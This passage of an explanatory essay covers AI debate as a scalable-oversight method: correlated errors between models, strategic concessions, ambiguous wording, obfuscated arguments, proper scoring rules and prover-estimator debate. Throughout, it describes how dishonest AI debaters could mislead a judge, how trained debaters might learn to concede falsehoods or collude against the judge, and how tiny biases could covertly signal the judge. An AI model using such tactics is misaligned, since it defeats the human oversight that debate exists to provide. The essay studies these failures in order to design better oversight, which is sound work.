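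Demski raised a related concern about training. Two debaters that share one neural network may give the same answer before they have learned to give good answers. If developers discard such cases because there is nothing to debate, the model gets no feedback on questions where its copies agree, even when their answer is false.

Using different models as debaters helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. With other factors such as accuracy held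 constant, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

Newer results also suggest that different models tend to make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models tested answered correctly, but a majority vote among them was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best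 single model.

None of these figures measures *f*, because the models answered questions separately and were not rewarded for finding each other's mistakes. A debater who reads a specific false subclaim and can win by refuting it may notice an error they would have made themselves. Still, the results make it hard to justify treating two models as independent witnesses.

Discussion between models can also produce agreement that has little to do with the truth. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several models tried to answer questions together through discussion. In 469 of the 1,963 cases where they disagreed at first (23.9%), all of them agreed on a wrong answer by the third round. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), identical models with seven to eight billion parameters gave up their own reasoning for the most common answer among their peers, at rates of up to 85.5%. These discussions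 were cooperative, and a debater who wins by disagreeing has less reason to give in. But the results show that a model may stop objecting to a claim without having found evidence for it.

*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for keeping records of how AI agents reach their decisions, recommends treating agreement between copies of one model as almost uninformative unless something else supports it, such as an outside check. In the formula, *f* would be barely higher than *t*. The paper presents this as a modelling assumption for ordinary discussions between models, so it does not show that concessions in a competitive debate are worthless. It also suggests a useful question about adding another debater, namely how different the new debater's errors are from those of the others.

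### A conditional judgment

Concessions also spare the judge from deciding whether each supporting statement is true. The judge decides only whether the conclusion follows from the agreed statements. Suppose the debaters in the ice cube problem agree that a floating ice cube pushes aside its own weight in water and that the ice weighs the same after it melts. The judge then only has to see that the meltwater will take up exactly the space the ice had occupied below the surface, so the water level stays the same. A judge can do this without having studied physics. But the answer would be just as convincing if one of the agreed points were false, because the judge has assessed only the step from the premises to the conclusion.

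The judge also needs to know what the debaters' words mean, and this can depend on rounds that are otherwise settled. Barnes and colleagues give an example from a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it. One debater argues that the water will overflow because the iceberg sits deeper, and displaces more, once the air has escaped. The iceberg's displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, although the total water displaced does not. If the term includes the air, the iceberg's displacement does not increase. If the last round is only about whether the displacement increases, a judge who reads that round alone could reasonably say that it does. The judge would have to read the first round to see that the debater's argument needs "the iceberg" to include the air.

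This is why judges see the earlier rounds as well as the last. Barnes and colleagues also let debaters number a piece of text and refer back to it, and the judge could trust these references to be accurate. This saved space but did not remove the ambiguity. When the honest debater explained that the opponent had changed the meaning of a word, it only sometimes worked. The judge has less to read than in an ordinary debate but may find it harder to understand.

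It is less clear what judges should do when they believe a stipulated subclaim is false. Suppose both debaters accept that 15 is prime, and their last dispute is about how many primes lie between 10 and 20. Under the stipulation the answer is five, but the judge knows it is four. A judge who follows the stipulation gives a verdict they know is wrong, while one who ignores it decides a question the debaters thought they had settled.

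Judges have good reason to follow stipulations in most cases. They need debate because they can't reliably answer the question themselves, and Barnes and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that smart, attentive judges often get wrong. If such a judge thinks an agreed statement about physics is false, the judge is often wrong. By Bayes' rule, a judge who is only mildly doubtful should also accept the stipulation. With *f* at 0.9 and *t* at 0.1, a judge who thinks a subclaim has a 60% chance of being false should lower that to about 14% once the opponent concedes it.

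A judge who was 95% sure that the subclaim was false should still be about 68% sure of that after the concession. If *f* is only 0.3, as it might be for two copies of one model, the judge should still be about 94% sure. The judge's confident objection may then be the only sign that both debaters share a mistake.

The assumption that one debater is honest gives the judge little guidance when both agree. If an agreed claim is clearly false, either both debaters have been dishonest or the honest one has made a mistake, and the judge can't make both lose. Barnes and colleagues argue that the verdict between two liars doesn't matter, since it doesn't change the best strategy. That may be acceptable when designing a training game, but it is little help to someone who needs to know whether to believe a particular verdict. Courts face a similar difficulty when both parties stipulate a fact that the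 judge doubts.

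## Why debaters concede, and how a concession can mislead

Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, the winner of the last round wins the whole debate. A debater who wants to win should therefore concede an objection if their chance of winning the debate after conceding, *c*, is higher than their chance of winning a further round about the objection, *w*, and challenge it if *w* is higher. Whether the objection is true matters only as far as it affects *c* or *w*.

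Barnes and colleagues noticed this problem in their own rules. In their example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that would succeed more than 10% of the time, even one that would usually fail. The honest debater has a reason to challenge the objection only if they are more likely to win the challenge than to win after conceding.

### A false objection worth conceding

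An honest debater can have a better chance of winning by conceding a false objection than by challenging it. In an invented example, they have a 90% chance of winning before the dishonest debater falsely objects to a minor step in their argument. The judge finds the subject confusing and would wrongly uphold the objection 15% of the time, so the honest debater would win 85% of the time by challenging it. Conceding would lower their chance only to 88%, because the step is minor. They therefore concede, and a false statement goes on the record as agreed by both sides.

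The dishonest debater gains whether the honest debater concedes or challenges, but this only works a limited number of times. If each concession lowers the honest debater's chance of winning by two percentage points, conceding three such objections would reduce it from 90% to 84%. Challenging one of them instead would give the honest debater an 85% chance, so the right to challenge limits the total loss to five points.

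A debater who never says anything they believe to be false could not make this concession, so they would have to challenge the objection and accept a lower chance of winning. But training rewards debaters for winning, so a model that starts out strictly honest may learn to concede false objections when doing so does little damage to its case.

People playing the honest side have made similar calculations. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people at New York University debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. In at least one debate, the person defending the correct answer lied because they thought it would help them win.

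### What the concession tells the judge

This undermines the instruction that judges would "more likely than not" have accepted a conceded objection. In the example above, the judge would have accepted it only 15% of the time. The concession shows only that *w* is smaller than *c*, so the probability that the judge would have accepted the objection, 1 − *w*, is greater than 1 − *c*.

| Debater's chance of winning after conceding | Chance that the judge would have upheld the objection |
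|---|---|
| 88% | More than 12% |
| 50% | More than 50% |
| 10% | More than 90% |

The instruction is therefore safe only if the concession leaves the debater with an even chance of winning or worse. A debater who is far ahead can concede almost any minor point, so the judge learns little from it, but one who gives up most of their case must have expected to lose the argument over what they conceded. Courts reason similarly when they trust a statement more because it harmed the person who made it.

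Challenges need the same caution, because a challenge from a losing debater is weak evidence that the objection is wrong. A dishonest debater who would have a 10% chance of winning after conceding should challenge any objection they have more than a 10% chance of defeating, including one the judge would uphold 85% of the time.

Judges could respond by treating every concession as an admission of a serious error. If this lowered the honest debater's chance of winning after conceding from 88% to 80%, the debater would challenge the false objection instead, and the judge would hear the argument. Concessions would then be rarer and more informative. But debaters would also argue over real but harmless slips, which the option to concede was supposed to prevent.

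Scoring debaters by the judge's confidence gives them even more reason to concede. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. Suppose the judge ends up 88% sure of the honest answer after a concession, but 99% sure of whichever side wins if the debaters contest the point. Conceding scores −0.18. Contesting scores −0.01 for a win and −6.64 for a loss, so it is better only if the honest debater expects to win at least 97% of the time. Under win-or-lose scoring, any chance of winning above 88% would be enough.

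Michael and colleagues also gave judges a small penalty for each extra round, but they did not penalize debaters because they worried that a debater who expected to lose would try to lose faster. Under such a penalty, a debater might also concede a defensible point just to avoid the extra rounds needed to defend it.

All of this assumes that debaters care only about winning, but current models sometimes concede when it clearly hurts them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade people of positions researchers had assigned them. When the person disagreed at first, the models succeeded 71% of the time if they did not concede and 8% if they did. Nearly half of the concessions came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Models assigned to argue that it reaches half its ten-day size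 on day 5 (the right answer is day 9) conceded 54% of the time. About a fifth of all concessions came in the model's first message, before the person had argued with it.

These concessions followed the truth, at least on that question. But in another experiment in the same study, the models did not concede in any of 702 conversations. The choice of questions does not fully explain this, because models defending falsehoods on the same questions had conceded 4.6% of the time in the earlier experiments. A judge could not rely on models to concede when they are defending falsehoods, and training them to win debates would probably make such concessions rarer.

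A debater may also concede because they cannot find the flaw in an argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes this difficulty as a major obstacle for earlier debate protocols.

### Making concessions cheap

Under win-or-lose scoring, a debater who is losing has nothing to lose by making bad arguments. Demski proposed a different system in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, in which the judge scores each turn separately:

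- a debater who convincingly rebuts the previous statement gets 1 point
- a debater who concedes, or says something unconvincing, gets 0
- a debater whose statement the opponent convincingly rebuts loses 2 points.

The scores add up over the debate, which may stop at random after any turn. A debater who has already lied therefore has no special reason to keep lying, because the rewards available on the next turn don't depend on what happened before.

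In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second replies that the person may have to move to a home that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI then points out that a friend could take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This also convinces the judge, the second AI concedes, and both finish with −1 point.

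Whether a false rebuttal pays depends on how likely the opponent is to expose it. Let *p* be the chance that the debate ends before the opponent can reply, and *r* the chance that the opponent convincingly rebuts the lie if it continues. The debater gains 1 point at once and loses 2 points with probability (1 − *p*)*r*. The expected score is

1 − 2(1 − *p*)*r*

Conceding scores 0, so lying is better than conceding whenever the lie's expected score is positive, which happens when (1 − *p*)*r* is less than one half. If the debate is at least as likely to end as to continue, the lie's expected score is never negative, even if the opponent is certain to expose the lie given the chance.

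The table gives the expected score when the chance of ending is 10%. It also shows what happens if the penalty is only 1 point.

| Chance that the opponent rebuts the lie | Expected score with a penalty of 2 | Expected score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| 90% | −0.62 | +0.19 |
| 50% | +0.10 | +0.55 |
| 30% | +0.46 | +0.73 |

With a penalty of 1, the expected score is 1 − (1 − *p*)*r*, which is positive unless the debate is certain to continue and the opponent is certain to rebut the lie. A debater would therefore always try a false rebuttal in the hope of having the last word, so Demski chose a penalty of 2. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending, this penalty deters lies that the opponent would expose more than about 56% of the time.

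The same formula applies to true rebuttals, because the judge awards points for being convincing. A debater who truthfully rebuts a lie may face a convincing false reply, and if the chance of this exceeds 56%, they do better by conceding and letting the lie stand. The scoring therefore encourages honesty only if opponents can rebut false statements much more reliably than true ones.

A larger penalty doesn't solve this. Deterring a lie that the opponent would expose 30% of the time would require a penalty of about 3.7 points. But that penalty would also discourage a true rebuttal if the opponent had more than a 30% chance of finding a convincing false reply.

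### Debaters who spare each other

Vojtěch Kovařík, who co-wrote the formal model of debate discussed earlier, had already argued that debate should be zero-sum, with one side's gain equal to the other's loss. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes his argument at length. He imagines a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but would also have a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

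If the debater starts with an even chance of winning, whether pointing out the flaw helps depends on how the debate is scored when the judge is confused. If confusion counts as a draw, worth half a win, pointing out the flaw gives the debater an expected score of 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 50%, or 54.5%. If both sides lose instead, the expected score is only 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%, so the debater does slightly better by saying nothing, and the judge never hears about the flaw. Kovařík concludes that any departure from zero-sum scoring may make debaters choose between exposing each other's mistakes and protecting their combined score.

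This objection applies to Demski's scoring, because every convincing rebuttal gives one side 1 point and takes 2 from the other. If two debaters convincingly rebut each other ten times each, both finish with −10. If the second debater accepts the first answer immediately, both finish with 0. Demski accepts that the game can resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by attacking but both do better if neither attacks. He adds that a debater who doesn't know whether the opponent is honest may sensibly resign at once. The judge then could not tell whether the debater conceded because the answer was right or to avoid losing points.

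Zero-sum scoring may not rule out cooperation either. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which tested how well weaker models can judge debates between stronger ones, warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. If the scores are truly zero-sum, the debaters cannot both raise their scores this way, so they would need a goal besides winning, such as getting the judge to accept a particular answer.

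Kovařík's objection doesn't affect one advantage of Demski's proposal. In an ordinary debate, one side often has to defend a worse answer, so developers can't penalise lying without also penalising a role that the game requires. Under Demski's scoring, the second debater can accept a good answer and lose nothing. If researchers could detect lies by examining a model's internal workings, they could punish every lie without disrupting the debate.

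Demski later decided that his case was weak. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that if every statement, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, nothing in the game distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones. No scoring system could then make honesty the only stable strategy. The first debater could lie, and the second would concede because the first would answer even a true rebuttal with another convincing lie. But if false rebuttals eventually run out, the honest debater also wins an ordinary zero-sum debate that is long enough.

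Demski conceded in a note he added to his post that he had given little argument for abandoning zero-sum scoring. He still preferred to assume that convincing lies always exist but are harder to find than honest replies. That might help training reach honest play, but he did not show that it would.

### Agreement leaves little to learn from

Early concessions also reduce what a model can learn from debates. If both debaters are honest under Demski's scoring, the second concedes as soon as possible, and the model gets little practice at answering false objections. If debaters concede 80% of the time at each opportunity, only 8 debates in 1,000 continue past the third, so there is the least training data for the later turns, where lies about lies would have to be exposed.

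When the debaters in a zero-sum debate agree on an answer, keeping the case instead of discarding it provides no useful reward signal. Whether the developers call a draw or pick a winner at random, each debater scores the same on average for a false answer as for a true one.

Models may also begin training with a tendency to agree too easily. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that models' excessive agreeableness often ended group discussions before they reached a correct answer, and that the groups were less accurate than a single model. *The Cost of Consensus* cites work by Wynn and colleagues in which discussion made groups of models less accurate over time, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. These discussions didn't have the rules or rewards of recursive debate, but the results suggest that developers may have to train models not to concede so easily before they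 can address strategic concessions.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models preferred positions that suited the judge's persona over positions that matched their own earlier beliefs. If debaters could choose their own answers, two such models might both choose the one the judge seemed to want and have nothing to debate. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which should help an honest debater, but only if someone argues the other side.

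Developers can guarantee that debaters disagree about the main question by assigning them opposite answers, as Michael and colleagues did. The debaters can still agree on false subclaims.

### Conceding to end the debate early

Debaters can also use agreement to hide a weakness. OpenAI's researchers saw dishonest debaters exploit ambiguous wording and build misleading arguments from true statements. A debater could concede harmless points to end the debate early. This possibility follows from the 2019 rules, but Barnes and colleagues do not report seeing it.

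A debate goes to the judge as soon as no challenged objection is left. A dishonest debater could therefore include several obvious but unimportant mistakes in an argument that also contains a less obvious, fatal one. The honest debater has 250 characters for objections, so correcting three small mistakes at 80 characters each would leave only 10 for anything else. The dishonest debater then concedes all three corrections. The debate ends there if the honest debater has conceded every objection to their own argument, or if the dishonest debater has raised none.

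The judge's instructions make this worse, because the judge must treat a lack of further objections as a sign that no obvious objection would have succeeded. The judge therefore finds the fatal subclaim more credible because nobody disputed it, even though the honest debater had only run out of room to object.

The honest debater's best defence is to ignore the small mistakes and use the space on the fatal one, which works if they have already found it and can explain it briefly. But the dishonest debater may still concede the fatal objection if the judge won't understand why it matters. In the ice cube debate, suppose the dishonest debater argues that the water level falls because the air escapes from the bubble. The honest debater objects that the bubble wasn't pushing aside any extra water. A judge who knows some physics will see that this ruins the argument, but another judge might think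 it a minor correction. By conceding the objection, the dishonest debater avoids a round in which the honest debater could have explained it step by step.

The honest debater can guard against this by also objecting to the structure of the argument. Here, they could say that the water level can't fall if the bubble pushed aside no extra water. The dishonest debater must then either concede that their conclusion is wrong or defend it in another round.

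The revised rules of 2020 make it harder for one debater to end the debate. Barnes and Christiano had both debaters say after each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. The debate ends only if neither is willing. If only one is willing, that debater chooses where the debate goes next, and if both are, one of them is picked at random to choose. A dishonest debater can still concede everything, but the honest debater can give up some score for another round. If that score is worth two percentage points, giving it up is worthwhile when another round would raise the honest debater's chance of winning from 70% to 90%, but not when the chance would rise only to 71%. A debater who doesn't know where the flaw is may therefore let the debate end.

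Stopping a debate too early can lead to a wrong verdict, although the available evidence comes from debates that judges ended. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 24 debates in which their judges chose the wrong answer. In 25% of them, the judge decided after a single round, before either debater could refute the other's replies. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing their mind. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations. The same rule could apply when a debater's concessions would otherwise end a recursive debate.

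### Agreeing to words with two meanings

Both debaters can accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. Barnes and colleagues often saw this in their physics debates. A dishonest debater would make a claim with two reasonable meanings, one that was true but did not support their conclusion and another that supported it but was false.

In the iceberg debate described earlier, the dishonest debater argues that the iceberg displaces more water when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The table shows how each part of the argument depends on whether "the iceberg" includes the air.

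| What "the iceberg" means | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | True | Does not follow |
| The ice and the air | False | Would follow |

Neither meaning makes both statements correct. But the honest debater has to choose which statement to dispute before the dishonest debater settles on a meaning. If the honest debater accepts the first statement, that the displacement increases, thinking only of the ice, the dishonest debater can defend the second by including the air. The judge then takes the first statement as settled and sees that the second would follow from it, so the honest debater appears to have conceded the case by accepting something true. If the honest debater disputes the first statement instead, the dishonest debater can defend it by talking only about the ice.

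The phrase "displacement due to the iceberg" is ambiguous in other ways too. It may mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the larger volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside. "Weight" may or may not allow for the slight lift from the surrounding air. The displaced substance could be water, air or both. Just four independent ambiguities, with two options each, give a phrase 16 possible meanings.

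Explaining all this to the judge takes up space. In a sample explanation from Barnes and colleagues, the honest debater says that the opponent first used the claim to mean that the total displacement increases and now defends it only for the ice. That takes about 220 characters, most of what a debater may write in one argument. The researchers expected the problem to be worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement. The judge can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because with so little space honest debaters are ambiguous too.

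The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, which lets the honest debater find out what the phrase means before deciding which statement to accept. A debater who discovers the second meaning only after accepting the statement may have to return to an earlier round, and the rules may penalize them for it.

### True subclaims that mislead together

A dishonest debater can also mislead the judge without saying anything false or ambiguous. Dishonest debaters in the early OpenAI debates often did this by breaking the problem down misleadingly. Once the researchers introduced recursion, the honest debater had to choose one claim for the next round, even when none of the claims was false.

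The ice cube problem can illustrate this. The dishonest debater says that the water level falls, and gives three reasons:

1. The bubble makes the cube bigger than the same amount of ice would be without it.
2. The air escapes when the ice melts.
3. The meltwater takes up less room than the cube did.

All three reasons are true. But the water level depends only on how much water the cube pushes aside while it floats, and the meltwater fills exactly that space. If the honest debater accepts all three, as they should, the judge may think little is left to dispute.

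The honest debater can make this point by accepting the three subclaims and disputing the dishonest answer to what Barnes and Christiano call the meta-debate question. This question, which the revised rules add to every argument, is which main answer the subanswers support. In the next round, the dishonest debater has to explain why the size of the whole cube should determine the water level. They may have to claim that the part of the cube above the surface also pushes water aside, which the honest debater can easily show to be false.

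The dishonest debater could answer with another set of true but misleading statements. The honest debater would then use the next meta-debate question, and so on. Each question takes one round of depth, and when no rounds are left, the judge has to decide whether the statements support the answer. The method therefore works only if the debaters can reduce the gap in the argument to something the judge can see without help.

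It also depends on the honest debater noticing what is missing. In the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater failed to present important evidence 46% of the time and did not respond to the opponent 21% of the time. These were free-form debates with no meta-debate question, but asking one would not have supplied the missing evidence. Having an opponent still helped. When one expert advised the judge without an opponent, 52% of the judge's mistakes involved a dishonest expert who withheld key evidence.

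Even a correct answer to the meta-debate question protects the judge only on the question under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater who wants both to win and to influence the judge on some other matter. If many accurate arguments support the right answer, the debater can choose the one that best serves this second aim. In a debate about whether a program works, for instance, a debater could draw every example from one supplier's faulty components, and the judge might come to distrust that supplier. The opponent has no reason to object, because the examples are true and the verdict is correct.

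Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically in a debate about a long computation with random steps. At each step, Alice reports the probability of the next result, and Bob either accepts her figure or ends the debate by challenging it. If he does, the judge estimates the probability from many samples and rules against Alice only if her figure is off by more than a permitted error. The permitted error depends on how sensitive the final answer is to mistakes along the way. At a sensitivity of 1 on the paper's scale, the permitted error is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

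If Alice reports 50.1% when the true figure is 50%, Bob would almost certainly lose a challenge, so he has to accept a number he knows is slightly wrong. Alice can raise or lower her figures by similarly small amounts to reveal something the judge did not ask about. The information she can convey is proportional to the number of rounds and to the square of the bias, but small biases don't affect who wins. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over several rounds, since a bias too small to challenge once may become clear when repeated. This check adds to the judge's work and limits only the kind of signalling Holland and colleagues studied.

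## When neither debater can find the flaw

A debater who makes a strategic concession knows what they are giving up, but an honest debater can also let a false subclaim stand because they cannot tell which one is false. They may be sure that the opponent's conclusion is wrong, and therefore that the argument contains a flaw. Recursive debate still makes them choose one subclaim to dispute, and the others stand.

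Barnes and Christiano described these obfuscated arguments in 2020. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying. Barnes and colleagues had already noted that the 2019 rules treated an argument as correct if the other debater could not show a flaw in it, so the rules offered no protection against obfuscated arguments.

### One false leaf out of four

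Barnes and Christiano show how such an argument works with an example from formal logic. The dishonest debater wants to defend a false statement, F. They pick another statement, A, which has a 50% chance of being true and which neither debater can check. They then make two claims:

1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. F is false here, so claim 2 is false if A is true, and claim 1 is false if A is false. Exactly one of the claims is false, but a debater who knows nothing about A can't tell which.

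The dishonest debater defends both claims in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, which are also as likely to be true as false:

- 1.1: B implies A.
- 1.2: If B implies A, then A is true.
- 2.1: C implies that A implies F.
- 2.2: If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

| A | B | C | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |
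| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |

In the first row, A is false and B is true. Then 1.1 is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. Leaves 1.2, 2.1 and 2.2 are all true, because an implication with a false premise counts as true. If A, B and C are independent, each row has a one in four chance.

The dishonest debater can keep splitting claims in two. At depth *d* there are 2ᵈ leaves and only one is false, so a single guess has a 1 in 2ᵈ chance of finding it. That chance is 1 in 1,024 at depth ten and about 1 in a million at depth twenty.

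At a depth of ten, the honest debater disputes one subclaim at each split and lets the other stand, so ten subclaims stand in all. Unless the debater reaches the false leaf, exactly one of those ten is false. In half of all debates it is the first, and in a quarter it is the second. Everything below a true subclaim in this example is also true, so the honest debater loses once they dispute a true subclaim. The judge then sees a true leaf, correctly judges it true, and gives the win to the wrong side.

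Objecting to both halves doesn't help, because the debate follows only one objection.

### Honest and dishonest arguments that look alike

The same method works in ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must also be strong enough to support their answer if the judge assumes it. They argue for the subclaim, argue from the subclaim to the answer, and then do the same for both arguments. After many repetitions, they either are defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

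Barnes and Christiano also give an example about RSA-2048, a product of two primes that is too large for the debaters to factor. The honest debater says the number has smaller factors and supports this with a quick test for primes and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one is false could factor RSA-2048.

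The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that some step must be wrong but they don't know which. A judge who checks one step of each argument will find the honest step correct, and will almost always find the dishonest one correct too.

In this case the judge might still see a difference, because checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody has found an error in the proof, there probably isn't one. Barnes and Christiano could not find a similar difference in the physics debates. Honest arguments there were also long, and an error in any of many statements could ruin them. The researchers wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 statements. The largest disagreement about any final statement was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident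 to favour the honest side.

A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. But experts often recognise a bad approach because they have solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into an argument for a layperson.

The rules have to cover the case where one debater says that an argument contains a flaw but cannot find it. If the argument stands, obfuscated arguments win, but if it falls, a debater can defeat a long, correct argument just by claiming that it must be wrong somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument has to be either small enough to search or robust, meaning that it is correct unless it contains many flaws.

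*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument. With ten subclaims per claim and a depth of four, they would have to write out all 10,000 leaves, while a recursive debate would need only 40 subclaims. Later protocols keep the recursion and require robust arguments.

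### Probabilities instead of yes or no

An honest debater who believes A has a 50% chance of being true can't say so if they can only accept or dispute "A is true". The revised rules of 2020 let them state that probability. In the example with four leaves, they can give each leaf a 75% chance of being true, although they also need a way to say that exactly one is false.

Win-or-lose scoring would reward a debater for claiming 99.99% when the honest figure is 98%, so the revised rules use a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, debaters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true probability is *p* and the dishonest debater says *q*, Barnes and Christiano's rule gives the honest debater an average lead, in bits, of

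*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Exaggeration therefore loses on average, whatever the true probability is.

The honest debater's average advantage can be hard to detect in training, as the logic example shows at a depth of ten. The honest debater gives a leaf a 99.90% chance of being true. Suppose the dishonest debater gives it 99.99%. In 1,023 debates out of 1,024, the leaf is true and the dishonest debater gains about 0.0013 bits. In the remaining debate, the leaf is false and the dishonest debater loses about 3.3 bits. Honesty is ahead by about 0.002 bits per debate, but this would show up in training only if the model were trained on the one debate in a thousand that reaches the false leaf. Until then, its scores would look just like those from a correct argument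 with an overcautious opponent.

### Prover-estimator debate

The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets a debater win without reaching the false leaf. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program whose logic is all in one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and the programmer may not know either. The reviewer can still doubt that the code works and ask for tests.

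Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. At the start, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no at random using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer. In the current version of the paper, each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
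2. Alice splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims, which also gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. The protocol draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and applies the aggregator to it. Alice gains or loses points depending on whether the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted.
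5. Alice chooses the subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the random draw. Alice's reward in a round is

*s* × *a* × (result − Bob's earlier probability)

where the result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and *a* is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The stake, *s*, grows from round to round and reaches 1 in the last. Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's.

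Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, on the understanding that exactly one is false. One false subclaim makes the whole claim false, which agrees with his 0%, so Alice gains nothing. She picks a subclaim and splits it into ten more. Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that one of these is false, so he gives each 99%. Alice picks one and says 99% is too low. If the judge finds it true, which happens 99 times out of 100, she gains 0.01. Otherwise she loses 0.99. Her average gain is zero, even though Bob never found the flaw.

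### What stability requires

An honest Alice must be able to beat a Bob who denies a true claim, which requires her argument to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

Suppose Alice supports a true claim with 100 subclaims, all of them true and all necessary to her argument. Bob can give the claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 99%. He is completely wrong about the claim but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so Alice has only small errors to challenge. If her argument were stable with ρ = 4, being off by 100 points on the claim would force Bob to be off by at least 25 points on some subclaim or contradict himself, and Alice could always pursue his largest error.

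The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round to make up for the shrinking errors. With ρ = 4, Bob loses as much from a 25-point error in the next round as from a 100-point error in this one. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues add up Bob's possible gains and losses over the whole debate, those from the intermediate rounds cancel. If Bob starts with an error of ε, he ends up at least (1/ρᵈ − 1/ρᵈ⁺¹)ε worse off than if he had been honest.

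The protocol has two proven guarantees. If Alice tells the truth, knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the proportion of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. She therefore earns most by answering correctly. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may make an honest Alice lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest one.

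The difference in reward can be small. With ρ = 4, a depth of four, and a largest possible reward of 1 in the last round, Alice earns at least 1/1,024 if she is always right and roughly nothing if she is always wrong.

Proving that a good Bob exists also doesn't provide a way to find him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities until Alice, using everything she can compute, can't tell them from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the truth, so nobody could do this in practice. The proof shows only that the finished Bob would be fairly small compared with Alice, and training would have to find him some other way. His size also grows with 2³ᑫ, which exceeds a billion when each claim has ten subclaims, so the theory works best when each claim has very few.

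The guarantee also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob adapts to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict in any particular debate could still be wrong.

### Whether honest arguments can be stable

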